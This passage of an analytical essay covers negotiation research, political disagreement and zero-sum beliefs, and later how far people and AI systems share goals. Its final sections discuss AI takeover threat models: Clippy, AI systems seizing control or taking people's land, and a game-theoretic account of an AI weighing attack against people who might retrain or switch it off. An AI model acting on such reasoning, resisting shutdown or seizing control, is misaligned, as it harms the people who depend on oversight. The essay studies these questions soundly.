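Even an honest partner may sell something the buyer would have got for free. Paul might have given up meat that year anyway, and even he may not know whether he would have. Neither a contract nor watching what he eats can settle the question. Ord therefore thinks moral trades work best over short periods and between people who know each other well. He also points out that if people pay others to stop eating meat, someone might start eating it to be paid to stop. If such offers did more harm than good, he expects people would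 stop making them.

### Finding out what the other side wants

To find a good exchange, A and B need to know which issues matter most to each other, but each has a reason to hide its priorities. Suppose A pretends that the taverns matter as much to it as the tax. B may then think that A gains nothing from the simple exchange, and offer to move the closing time a quarter of the way towards what A wants. A gets 9.25 and B gets 6.75. B still does better than by meeting halfway, but because of A's lie, B gets 2.25 less and A gets only 0.25 more. If both tell the same kind of lie, they will seem to have nothing to exchange, and each may end up with 5.

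People can also fail to notice that they agree. Suppose repairing a bridge is worth 4 to A and 4 to B, but each assumes the other is against it. If they compromise by repairing half of it, and half a repair is worth half as much, each gets 2 instead of 4. A party that notices the agreement may keep quiet about it, so that it can pretend to concede the repair and ask for something in return.

Psychologists use the term "lose-lose agreement" for a settlement that wastes a shared interest in this way. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, analysed 32 experiments together and found that such agreements are widespread. They also examined how these agreements relate to people's beliefs about each other's interests, and whether practice helps people avoid them. They believe lose-lose agreements leave both sides less prosperous and less satisfied,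 whether they are individuals or organisations.

An earlier review, *Negotiation behavior and outcomes* (Thompson, 1990), found that negotiators' judgements are biased and that these biases are associated with inefficient results. Personality appeared to matter little. The association doesn't prove that biased judgements cause bad deals, since negotiators who tell each other very little might misjudge each other and also miss opportunities.

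Experiments with teams also suggest that information matters. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) compared teams with people who negotiated alone. When at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately, found more shared interests and more issues to trade, and made a higher joint profit. Teams of friends made less accurate judgements than other teams and reached fewer agreements based on shared interests and trades.

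The results didn't show that teams had an advantage over a single opponent, although both the teams and the people negotiating alone believed a team would have one. A person who faces a team may therefore have less to fear than they expect, because the team can help find gains for both sides without necessarily taking a larger share.

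## Trivial and deep disagreements in politics

The LessWrong commenter who introduced the egg-breakers thought that most human conflicts resemble theirs, but didn't know whether the quarrel between socialists and libertarians does. That depends on whether one side loses when the other gets better at reaching its goals. Counting the issues on which they disagree, or looking at how angry they are, doesn't show this.

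### Questions to ask about a dispute

A dispute is deep for a person or group if the contested goal outweighs the shared ones. We can measure this by asking voters what they would accept in exchange for losing on the contested issue, but not by asking only which side they take. Suppose a voter's own party would run schools and hospitals badly, its opponents would run them well, and the difference is worth 10 points to her. If she would lose 4 points from the opponents' policy on the contested issue, she is 6 points better off when they govern. If she would lose 15, she is 5 points worse off, and the dispute is deep for her even if the parties agree on everything else.

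Some political disputes are about facts. Forethought describes two people who disagree over whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. One way to check is to ask each side what it would want if the other's forecast were right. If each would then switch to the other's position, they share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. But people may not answer honestly, and some may have chosen their forecast to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

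A factual dispute can still do a lot of damage. Suppose two health ministers both want fewer people to die of a disease, but one wrongly believes that a harmful drug cures it. If she gets better at distributing drugs, more people will take it, whereas getting better at checking results would lead her to withdraw it. Her rival should therefore welcome her getting better at learning the facts, but has reason to fear her becoming more effective while she is still wrong.

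It also matters whether the parties want the contested thing for its own sake or only as a means to something else, since a conflict over a means can end when they find a better one. Agreement on a means can end the same way, so we should ask the same question about their shared goals.

Some issues can be divided. A tax rate can be set anywhere between two proposals, and a federation can let each province make its own rules. Letting provinces differ would satisfy egg-breakers who only want to eat breakfast their own way, but not those who think breaking an egg at the wrong end is wrong everywhere. When an issue can't be divided, the losing side can still get its way on something else if it is willing to trade, as with the land tax and the taverns.

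### Values people refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred if its holders refuse to exchange it for money or other ordinary goods. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) draws on research into such values by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the anthropologist Scott Atran. People who negotiate over what they consider right and wrong are especially unwilling to trade concessions, and may feel like sell-outs if they do. Sacred values can escalate conflicts between groups, and people may even use them to justify violence.

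A goal that someone would never trade for anything has, in effect, infinite weight, so no improvement in roads or harvests can make up for losing it. A single clash over such a sacred value would be enough to make a dispute deep. But people sometimes quietly make trades they say they would never make. A government may declare that human life has no price and still decline to fund a costly treatment that would save a few patients. Its budget is better evidence than its declaration of how much weight it gives to saving lives. A party may also call something sacred as a bargaining tactic.

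Sacred values can be vague enough to leave room for agreement. Field research by Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, cited by Schuster and colleagues, suggests that a deal may become possible when the parties reinterpret the values they want to honour. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "the sanctity of marriage". People disagree about what it means and whether it is compatible with same-sex marriage. A negotiator who looks for such a reinterpretation may get further than one who offers money, because such offers, as Tomasik warned, can make people less willing to compromise.

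### Why bitterness is poor evidence

People can take sides against each other even when nothing is at stake. In their review *Conflict and Competition*, Rahal and van Beest (2021) describe experiments in which Henri Tajfel and others put strangers into groups. Members favoured their own group even though they were anonymous, had no common past or future, and had no conflict of interest with the other group.

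People who harm another group, even at a loss to themselves, aren't necessarily hostile to it. In one game in the review, two groups of three play against each other, and each player starts with 10 units. A player who keeps a unit gets 2 for it. If she invests it instead, she and her two teammates each receive 1 and her three opponents each lose 1, so she ends up 1 worse off than if she had kept it. If all six players invest everything, they each finish with 0 instead of the 20 they would have had by keeping everything.

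When researchers gave players a way to help their own group without hurting the other, most of them preferred it, so the harm they did in the original game may not have come from hatred. An election campaign is more like the original game, because it is hard to help one's own party win without making the other lose. Campaigners may therefore do their opponents a lot of harm out of loyalty to their own side.

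Believing that opponents have different values can also cause bitterness, even if those values don't get in the way of anyone's goals. Psychologists have long found that people dislike groups whose values differ from their own. The dissertation *Values, Goals, and Threats* (Lee, 2017) argued that this research had confused difference with incompatibility. Two fraternities that both want to be the most popular on campus are rivals because they share a value. A group that prizes humility has different values from one that prizes achievement, but it won't compete with that group for attention.

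Lee asked Americans recruited online to rate how they felt about eight imaginary groups, each devoted to one value, such as power, humility or protecting the welfare of all people. The participants then chose a real group they belonged to and reported its values. Lee had worked out in advance which pairs of values were compatible. An imaginary group's values could be similar to or different from those of the participant's own group, and compatible or incompatible with them. Of the 230 participants with usable answers, 66 had rated groups of all four kinds.

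On a scale from 1 to 9, these 66 people's negative feelings averaged 3.60 towards groups with incompatible values and 2.22 towards groups with compatible ones. Whether the values were different or similar mattered much less, with averages of 3.05 and 2.76 respectively. Setting other effects aside, compatibility accounted for 53 per cent of the remaining variation and similarity for 5 per cent. Different values provoked more negative feelings than similar ones only when they were also incompatible.

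The contrast was weaker when Lee drew five overlapping samples of 200 people from all 230 participants. In these samples, compatibility accounted for 16 to 23 per cent and similarity for 3 to 11 per cent, and people felt somewhat more negative about different values even when they were compatible. Lee classed similar values as incompatible in only two cases, power paired with power and achievement paired with achievement. Almost anyone would probably dislike a group that wants to control other people, so part of the effect may come from the particular values Lee used.

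The feelings weren't always mutual. The 70 participants whose groups cared most about everyone's welfare disliked the group that sought power, but the eight whose groups cared most about power felt warmly towards the group devoted to everyone's welfare. Eight people are too few to show much, though Lee found a similar pattern when counting each participant's top three values instead of only the first. This may be because people who want power see peaceful neighbours as an opportunity. If so, warm feelings may be as poor a guide to shared goals as bitterness is.

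### Bargaining over values

How the parties think about a dispute can also make it harder to settle. In *Whatever We Negotiate Is Not What I Like*, Schuster, Majer and Trötschel (2020) report two experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, in which some people negotiated for the sake of values and others for practical benefits. The two sides' values differed but were not opposed, yet people who negotiated over values tended to see them as clashing. These people were more reluctant to make trade-offs and offered more compromises, and in the larger experiment they got worse results for themselves and for the two sides together.

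In a 2022 study by Schuster and colleagues, each of 253 participants managed a travel company that had to agree with another company on four hotel sites out of twelve. In one version, the participant's company had a code of values that favoured protecting the environment, while the other company wanted to protect local customs and historic places. In the other version, the participant's customers wanted nightlife, while the other company's customers wanted seclusion. The participants thought they were dealing with a person, but a program played the other company. If they hadn't found the best available deal by the end, the program proposed it.

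About half the participants also read some advice after making their first offer. It encouraged them to treat the other side as a partner, to be curious about its priorities, and to think of unusual solutions. The table shows how satisfied people were, on a scale from 1 to 7, if they ended up with the best available deal:

| | Negotiated over values | Negotiated over customers' wishes |
|---|---|---|
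| No advice | 4.79 | 5.47 |
| Advice | 5.22 | 5.32 |

Without advice, people who negotiated over values were 0.71 standard deviations less satisfied than people who negotiated over customers' wishes, although their deals were equally good. They also had less respect for the other negotiator as a person of equal worth. With advice, the difference in satisfaction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant, and the difference in respect disappeared.

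The advice helped their bargaining less. Each participant proposed eight sites over two rounds. Those who negotiated over values chose an average of 2.7 sites that neither company favoured, compared with 1.7 for the others, and the advice didn't change this. Such offers are like meeting halfway on both the land tax and the taverns, when each side could have had its way on the issue it cared about more. But the two kinds of negotiator didn't differ significantly on the study's main measure of trade-offs. The clearest effect was on how people felt about a good deal. This could matter in politics, because leaders have to defend the agreements they make.

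Pointing out what the two sides have in common might help resolve a shallow dispute. Harinck and Druckman (2017) tested this approach in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, an experiment with 127 pairs of negotiators. Pairs who disagreed over values generally got worse joint results than pairs who disagreed over resources, and stressing a shared identity didn't improve their results. But when negotiators first thought about positive aspects of the other person, pairs who disagreed over values did better than those who disagreed over resources. In a later study, *Values and interests*, Harinck and Druckman got the best joint results when they encouraged such thoughts indirectly and a mediator took a directive approach.

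Another option is to talk less about values. The dissertation *Mediating value conflicts* describes research in which people saw more common ground when researchers played down the values in a disagreement and emphasised the interests. It also describes studies in which discussing values in a workshop before negotiating helped the parties separate the practical question from the moral one.

*The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) reports that people who negotiated over interests were more likely to assume that one side could gain only what the other lost. Moving a conversation from values to interests may therefore replace one exaggerated conflict with another.

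### Who thinks that gains come at others' expense

Some people make the same assumption about society as a whole. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked how far people agreed with four statements. One was that if an ethnic group becomes richer, it is generally at the expense of other groups. The others made similar claims about income classes, countries that trade with each other, and people without American citizenship.

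People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. Democrats scored somewhat higher on average than Republicans, but scores varied about as much within each party. Many people in both parties had moderate scores.

An average difference can be misleading when two groups overlap this much. Suppose Democrats score 0.05 higher on average and the standard deviation in each party is 0.2. A randomly chosen Democrat would then be more zero-sum than a randomly chosen Republican only about 57 per cent of the time.

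The parties also see conflict on different issues. Democrats were more likely to think that gains come at others' expense when the question was about income, ethnicity or trade, while Republicans were more likely to think so when it was about citizenship.

Zero-sum beliefs may partly reflect experience. In the American survey, people whose families had risen in income over the generations were less zero-sum. Using a separate survey of 72 countries, Chinoy and colleagues found that people were also less zero-sum if their country's economy had grown faster during their first 20 years. Someone who grew up in a stagnant economy may have been right that some people's gains meant losses for others, but may go on believing it after conditions improve. These findings are correlations, so they don't prove that growth changes people's minds.

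Even if opponents have a lot in common, they may not know it. The negotiators Schuster, Majer and Trötschel studied saw a clash between values that weren't opposed. Lee also cites research in which people expected more hostility from groups whose values they thought differed from their own. We can't tell from either result how badly party supporters misjudge each other. But a group that expects hostility may prepare for it, and the other side may take those preparations as a threat.

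### Redistribution and immigration

American disputes over redistribution and immigration show how the questions about depth work in practice. Part of the argument over redistribution is factual. If the rich get richer at the expense of the poor, taxing them can make up for some of the harm. If their success makes others richer too, the same tax may leave everyone with less. Chinoy and colleagues found that people with a more zero-sum outlook were more in favour of redistribution, even after allowing for party, education and income. The table shows the expected difference in support, on a scale from 0 to 1, between someone at the top of the zero-sum index and someone at the bottom:

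| Household income | Index with all four questions | Index without the question about income |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| $25,000 to $55,000 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| $55,000 to $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Over $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The last column leaves out the question about income, which is so close to the question of redistribution that including it could measure the same opinion twice. The link is weaker without it but doesn't disappear. The link is also stronger among richer people, who would have to pay for redistribution, so self-interest alone can't explain it. However, the belief may not cause the support. Someone who already favours higher taxes on the rich may be readier to agree that the rich gain at others' expense.

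Agreement on the facts wouldn't end this dispute. Some people want more equality for its own sake, while others think people are entitled to keep what they earned fairly. Still, the issue is easy to divide, because governments can raise or lower taxes and benefits by small amounts. Legislators can also trade these changes for others when they negotiate a budget. Even people who treat property or medical care as a right that nobody should bargain over can often accept a tax rate they consider too high or a benefit they consider too low.

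The argument over immigration is also partly about facts, such as how immigrants affect wages, housing and growth. People with a more zero-sum outlook tended to support stricter policies. Among people who weren't immigrants and had no immigrant parents or grandparents, the difference between the top and bottom of the index was 0.17, or 0.07 without the question about citizenship. Chinoy and colleagues found a weaker link for immigration than for the other policies they studied. They suggest that citizens who think immigrants gain at their expense have a selfish reason to keep them out, but may also see immigrants as the poorer group and hesitate to act against them.

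People can also agree on every forecast about immigration and still disagree about how much each person's welfare counts. Suppose a policy would make citizens worse off by 2 units in total and immigrants better off by 10. Someone who gives an immigrant's welfare a tenth of the weight of a citizen's puts the overall effect at −2 + 1 = −1 and opposes the policy. Someone who gives it half the weight gets −2 + 5 = 3 and supports it. New evidence could settle the argument by showing that citizens would lose less than 1 unit, in which case both would support the policy, or more than 5, in which case both would oppose it. If the loss is between 1 and 5 units, they still disagree.

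A government can adjust the number of visas as easily as a tax rate, but it must either deport a family or let it stay. Some people think their country has a duty to shelter refugees whatever the cost. Others feel the same way about their country's right to decide who enters, or want to preserve a way of life for its own sake. For these reasons, immigration looks like a deeper dispute than redistribution for many people. But someone who can't afford medical treatment, or who would have to sell a family business to pay a tax bill, may have more at stake in redistribution.

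The disputes also don't follow party lines exactly. Chinoy and colleagues found that the most zero-sum Democrats were more likely to want stricter immigration controls, and that more zero-sum Republicans were less likely to oppose redistribution. On one of these issues, a Democrat may therefore have an ally in the other party and an opponent in her own.

None of this shows how much people care about either dispute compared with the goals they share. Pelc's surveys come closest. Most people chose to redirect both their own donation and an opponent's to charity, even when the cause was abortion, though the money was imaginary. That suggests many people value some shared goals more than a stalemate on a contested issue, but it doesn't show that they would accept defeat on that issue in return for better hospitals.

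Whether a rival's abilities harm you also depends on how it uses them. People who disagree with a government about immigration can still welcome it getting better at running hospitals. But those who want more immigration have a lot to fear if a restrictive government gets better at deporting people, and those who want less will hope that a government that favours more doesn't get better at speeding up admissions.

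### Whether present agreement will last

Much of this evidence supports the commenter's hopeful view. Hostility can arise without a conflict of interest, people see clashes between values that don't oppose each other, and supporters of different parties overlap. Forethought accepts that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. It also accepts that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but doubts that this agreement will last.

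Its main reason is that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many different ends. Suppose one person thinks a good life is a pleasant one and another thinks it is one in which people get what they want. Both want better hospitals now, because illness is unpleasant and stops people from getting what they want. With far more advanced technology, the first person might aim for uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything. The second would see little value in such a life.

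Growing power can turn agreement into conflict. Suppose B controls a budget. Each of the first 20 units B spends on health is worth 3 to A and 3 to B, and further spending on health is worth nothing. B can also spend on its own idea of a good life, where each unit is worth 2 to B and −1 to A. B therefore pays for health first, so each unit added to its budget helps A up to the 20th and harms A after that.

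| B's budget | Spent on health | Spent on B's idea of a good life | What A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | −20 |

A benefits from B's growing power until the budget reaches 20, then loses from every further increase, again because of satiation. An instrumental goal adds another danger. If B wants healthy people only as a means, it may find a way to do without them and stop spending on health altogether. With a budget of 100, A would then get −100 instead of −20. If B valued health for its own sake, A could at least count on B to keep paying for hospitals.

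Forethought gives another reason to expect disagreement to grow. People with unusual moral views now face pressure to conform, because others may refuse to trade or cooperate with them. In 1890, after intense pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that Mormons should stop practising polygamy. Groups that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would feel less of this pressure. But most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, so an agreement that begins under pressure can become sincere.

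People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart. After 10 metres they are less than 2 metres apart, but after 100 miles they are more than 17 miles apart. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together. People who keep arguing with each other, marrying each other and raising children in the same towns may not drift apart so steadily.

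Better information might settle many factual disputes, and Forethought expects advanced AI to help with this. But it points out that politicians tend to choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to advance it rather than whether it is right. People could use AI advisers in the same way. Even if they didn't, people who start from different values might still reach different conclusions after long reflection.

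This argument is about what might happen, and Forethought doesn't measure how much present agreement is instrumental. It also says that the point where people run out of shared improvements could be very far from the world today. Many people still lack good medical care, and the first rows of the table describe their situation better than the last. The surveys and experiments cover people with limited power who have to live together, so they can't show what the same people would do without those limits.

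The hopeful view is therefore more convincing for ordinary politics than for a future in which some parties have vastly more power. But even today, a party can stop depending on its opponents. It may agree to protect their freedoms because it needs their votes in a coalition, then lose that reason when it wins a large majority. People on both sides have good reason to be pleased if one party finds a cure for a common disease. But a party's opponents should ask which of their shared goals it would still want to pursue if it found a way to govern without ever needing them again.

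## People and AI systems with partly shared goals

Even a political party with a huge majority depends on people who didn't vote for it, because they pay taxes, staff the hospitals and may vote it out later. An AI system that could do all the necessary work itself might not depend on anyone. So whether people gain as AI systems become more capable depends on the systems' goals and on how much the systems control.

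AI researchers often illustrate the danger with Clippy, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Clippy doesn't aim to harm people, but it would use their land, their factories and eventually their bodies to make paperclips. Real systems may share far more of our goals than Clippy does. But as in the town budget example, a party that controls everything can seriously harm another party even if it shares most of that party's goals.

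### Would other people be any safer?

The same argument applies to people. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls an earlier essay in which he showed that this reasoning leads us to mistrust more and more parties. People who agree today might want very different things if they had unlimited power. For example, someone who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with happy minds, while someone who wants as little suffering as possible might prefer it empty.

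If we take the argument to its limit, each person can trust only themselves, and only as they are today, since next year they may want something slightly different. Carlsmith draws a milder lesson from the comparison. He thinks the danger from AI is largely a more intense form of a problem people already have, how to keep a balance of power between parties that want different things.

The argument assumes that one party optimises very hard and nobody can stop it. Most people live without trouble next to neighbours whose values would be alarming in a dictator. Similarly, A was safe in the town as long as it kept enough of the budget to pay for the parks.

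A balance of power between AI systems doesn't help people unless they or their allies have enough power to protect what they care about. If one system wants paperclips, another staples and a third drawing pins, the systems may strike deals with each other that leave people with nothing.

### The comparison with population growth

One objection is that if adding powerful parties with different goals always made us worse off, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because each newcomer reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet a typical person seems unlikely to be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, even with ten times as large a share. More people make more inventions, specialise more and offer each other more to trade, so a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth more. On this view, people might also do well in a world of 8 billion people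 and 72 billion AI systems of roughly human ability.

An invented example shows the assumption behind the objection. Ten settlers on an island each produce 10 units a year. When twenty newcomers with different goals arrive, each settler's share of the vote falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

| What the newcomers do | What each settler has |
|---|---|
| Work and trade, so that everyone produces 12 units | 12 |
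| Work and trade, but vote to spend 30 per cent of everyone's income on temples the settlers don't want | 8.4 |
| Add nothing, but take an equal share of what the island already produces | 3.3 |
| Take everything by force | 0 |

The settlers gain in the first row because the newcomers produce something, trade it, and follow rules that let the settlers keep what they earn. In the second row, the newcomers still obey the law, but they have the votes to change it. The settlers then gain only if the temples cost less than a sixth of their income.

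It is less clear how kind the newcomers have to be. Most people care at least a little about strangers and rarely steal even when nobody is looking. People who broke their promises whenever it was safe would be much worse to live among. But selfish people also have reasons to behave well, because others punish thieves and stop trading with cheats. A selfish baker still sells bread because he needs customers. These reasons disappear if he no longer needs customers and nobody is strong enough to punish him, and many people fear that very capable AI systems will be in that position.

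The settlers also need something to sell. Suppose one of them earns 10 units a year from her labour, and AI systems then offer to do the same work for 2. If she has to match their price and the price of everything she buys halves, her 2 units buy what 4 used to buy. Her neighbour, who owns land that the AI systems want to rent, may grow rich. Human newcomers rarely make everyone else's labour nearly worthless, but AI systems might. People would then benefit from the larger economy only if they owned part of it or had some other claim on what it produced.

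How far ahead someone looks matters too. Faster progress may bring a cure within her lifetime, which is a good reason to welcome newcomers of any kind. But if she cares mainly about the distant future, she may prefer slower growth, since the same inventions would probably come eventually and people with her values would have a larger share of the result.

### Rivals who obey the law

Carlsmith separates two fears about AI systems with different goals. One is that they will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that they will gain control of the long-term future and use it for something worthless. People usually treat these as a single fear, because a system with the right values would do neither.

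To separate them, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and keep boxes of them in their garages. A tolerant society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. But they are more productive and better organised than everyone else. They make the whole population richer and healthier, and through fair, voluntary deals they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They will always respect other people's rights and leave everyone else plenty of room by today's standards, but they will turn most of the future's resources into paperclips.

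Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't put it in the same class as an invasion. We may use force against someone who breaks into our home, but not against someone who settles empty land before we do, merely because we would have put the land to better use. He notes that distant galaxies don't belong to us in any meaningful sense.

Whether the group's success is good for a particular person depends on how much she values each outcome. Suppose it improves her own life by 20 units, but the galaxies would otherwise have gone to something she values. She gains overall if that other use of the galaxies was worth less than 20 units to her.

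Carlsmith calls the way we should treat such parties "niceness". A nice party gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it, which corresponds to a negative k in the formula for relative gains. It also accepts limits on what it may do to them. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with unlimited power could have the same reason as Clippy to kill everyone, because human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure. A nice party would not kill people to put their matter to better use. Carlsmith doesn't think a nice party should adopt everyone's preferences as its own, since some people are sadists. He also accepts that we may enter someone's home to stop them torturing a child.

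Carlsmith applies the same idea to who should influence the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that if people ever had a very advanced AI system they could align reliably, it should do what living people would want if they were wiser and better informed, insofar as they would agree. He wanted to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly for fairness. Carlsmith argues that fairness may also require including AI systems whose interests matter morally. If we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the same argument would exclude a lot of people.

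There may also be a practical reason to include AI systems. People and AI systems could have comparable power for a time, and an AI system that expects a fair share of the future has more reason to help people build it. Carlsmith does not work out such an arrangement in detail.

The paperclip lovers are a best case, because Carlsmith stipulates that they will never turn on anyone. He stresses that he doesn't predict misaligned AI systems will be like them. He also warns that good rules are not enough for a good future, because every party could honour its contracts in a world where love, joy and even consciousness had disappeared. These will survive only if some parties care about them and have enough power to preserve them.

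### When the fastest-growing values win

A party that cares about things like music and looking after the old may lose power as a result. Suppose A and B start with equal resources, and whatever they reinvest doubles every decade. B reinvests everything, while A spends a tenth of its resources each decade on music and care for the old. After a century, A has grown 357-fold and B 1,024-fold, so A's share of the total has fallen from 50 per cent to 26 per cent. After five centuries, it is about half a per cent.

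A is still far richer than it was at the start. As on the island, a shrinking share harms A only if the parties compete for something fixed, such as land, or if B becomes strong enough to take what A has.

A could also copy B by reinvesting everything for five centuries before turning to music. AI researchers call the idea that a party can always copy a rival's strategy like this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It fails if the party values something it can't postpone. For example, a party that wants to care for people who are old now can't wait five centuries to do it, and a party that objects to lying can't put off being honest until it has won.

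Agreements can prevent some of the waste. Two parties that would both rather spend their money on something else can agree to build fewer weapons. But suppose B wants growth for its own sake, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. B gains nothing it wants from restraint, so A can't persuade it to slow down unless A can offer it more growth later.

A would then have to stop such parties from arising or becoming powerful. That could mean controlling what everyone is allowed to build, and a government with that much control might become a tyranny or end progress. It is also uncertain how bad a world of growth-seekers would be. They would need intelligence and advanced technology, and might have to cooperate, but nobody knows whether they would be conscious or enjoy anything.

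### Property and contracts for AI systems

If an AI system wants something other than growth for its own sake, people may be able to offer it a deal. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that property and contract rights could move people and AI systems out of a strategic conflict in which each side attacks the other.

The relationship between people and an AI system can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking. People can attack the system by switching it off or retraining it, and the system can attack people by seizing control. With the usual payoffs, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Either side can prefer to attack without hating the other, and a promise not to attack gives little protection if nobody can enforce it.

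Now suppose the system can own property and make binding contracts. It works for people, and they pay it with computing time that it can use for its own goals. If trade raises the payoff from peace to 8 for each, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner, because 8 is more than 5. Attack is still the better choice against a party that attacks, so some trust is necessary. At a peace payoff of T, a party should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will also hold back is at least

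1 / (T − 4)

This is 50 per cent if T is 6 and 25 per cent if T is 8, so the two need less trust in each other when they can gain more from trade.

A right not to be attacked would achieve less by itself, because the peace payoff would stay at 3 without trade. Contracts matter because one side usually has to deliver first. If an AI system does work worth 10 units for a promised payment of 4, people can keep all 10 unless a court makes them pay. A system that expects not to be paid won't do the work.

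The most serious difficulty is that the payoffs change as the system becomes more capable. If it could get 50 by attacking alone, a peace worth 8 would not restrain it. People might still be useful to a system that is better than they are at everything, because it can't do everything at once. But suppose it gains 1 unit a year by trading with a farmer and would gain 3 by covering her farm with solar panels. It would then prefer taking her land to trading with her, and only the law or its own scruples would protect her.

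The law needs someone to enforce it. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cites experiments in which people managed a limited shared resource substantially better when they could punish each other. Such punishment works among people of roughly equal strength, but a court run by people could not easily punish AI systems much stronger than the police. Other AI systems that wanted to keep their own property might help.

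Property rights could also make AI systems richer, and wealth can buy influence over the law. If the systems behaved like the paperclip lovers, people would be safe but would end up with little say over the future; otherwise, people would have helped to strengthen a future attacker. Property rights therefore look most useful while both sides can still hurt each other and both have something to sell.

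### Competition between AI advisers

People may also benefit when AI systems with different goals compete. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who gets advice from AI systems and then makes her own decision. The companies behind the systems each want to influence what she does.

In their main example, a doctor consults AI assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. With invented numbers for one patient, where each assistant adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug, the utilities could be:

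| Drug prescribed | Doctor | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 3 | Average of the assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each assistant likes its own sponsor's drug best, but their average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does, because the three biases cancel out. The theorem requires a weighted mixture of this kind. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

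|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every decision the user could make and every possible state of the world. Here U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, u is the user's, and ε is the largest remaining error. In the table, weights of one third and a c of −0.1 make ε zero.

In the version of the model with the fewest assumptions, every provider commits to a way of answering questions, much as a company does when it releases a finished model. The user works out how well she would do with each system, picks the best one, and uses only that. All the providers, including those she rejected, then get whatever utility her decision gives them. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium

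user's expected utility ≥ U* − 2ε

where U* is what she could expect from a perfectly aligned system.

To prove this bound, suppose the user were getting less. Any provider could start answering as a perfectly aligned system would, and she would switch to it. In an equilibrium no provider wants to make that change, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one the change would bring about. A weighted mixture of their utilities must then be at least as high for the present outcome. Apart from the constant, the mixture is always within ε of the user's utility, so it can be at most ε too high for the present outcome and at most ε too low for the better one. She therefore can't be losing more than 2ε.

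The guarantee depends heavily on which drug makers have an assistant on the market. If the maker of drug 3 has none, an equal mixture of the other two has an ε of 0.075. The doctor could then lose up to 0.15, more than the difference between the best and second-best drugs.

Consulting several biased advisers isn't enough if they don't compete. In another of their examples, a judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the truth, and each advises her as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions, so he calls every defendant guilty. The defence lawyer benefits only from acquittals, so she calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without any advice.

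This can't last once the advisers take each other into account. The prosecutor's payoff is 2 for convicting a guilty defendant and 1 for convicting an innocent one. He averages 2/3 while the defence lawyer misleads the judge. He could average 4/3 by telling the truth, even though he would lose any chance of convicting the innocent. The judge would then get 2, the best possible result.

### How realistic the conditions are

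One reason to expect a good mixture is that developers may all aim at what users want and miss in different directions. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough systems will be accurate. Collina and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of systems to exceed

(ln(2 × decisions × states) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 10 possible decisions, 100 states, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5 per cent, this comes to 530 systems. Far fewer may do in practice, but developers also train their systems on similar data and by similar methods. An error that all the systems share doesn't shrink however many of them we average.

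The researchers tested the mixture condition on 1,000 moral scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played the user by scoring each scenario as an everyday person with common sense. It then scored the scenarios again under 100 reworded instructions, to imitate 100 imperfect attempts to match the user. The researchers fitted a weighted mixture of these scores on some of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. The mixture's mean squared error was about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single system. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the error was about 71 per cent lower.

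The weights mattered, because on the films a simple average did worse than the best single system. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the reworded instructions with distinct points of view, such as those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films. In a further test, they tried to match individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys with mixtures of nine language models, and the best mixture again matched people better than any single model.

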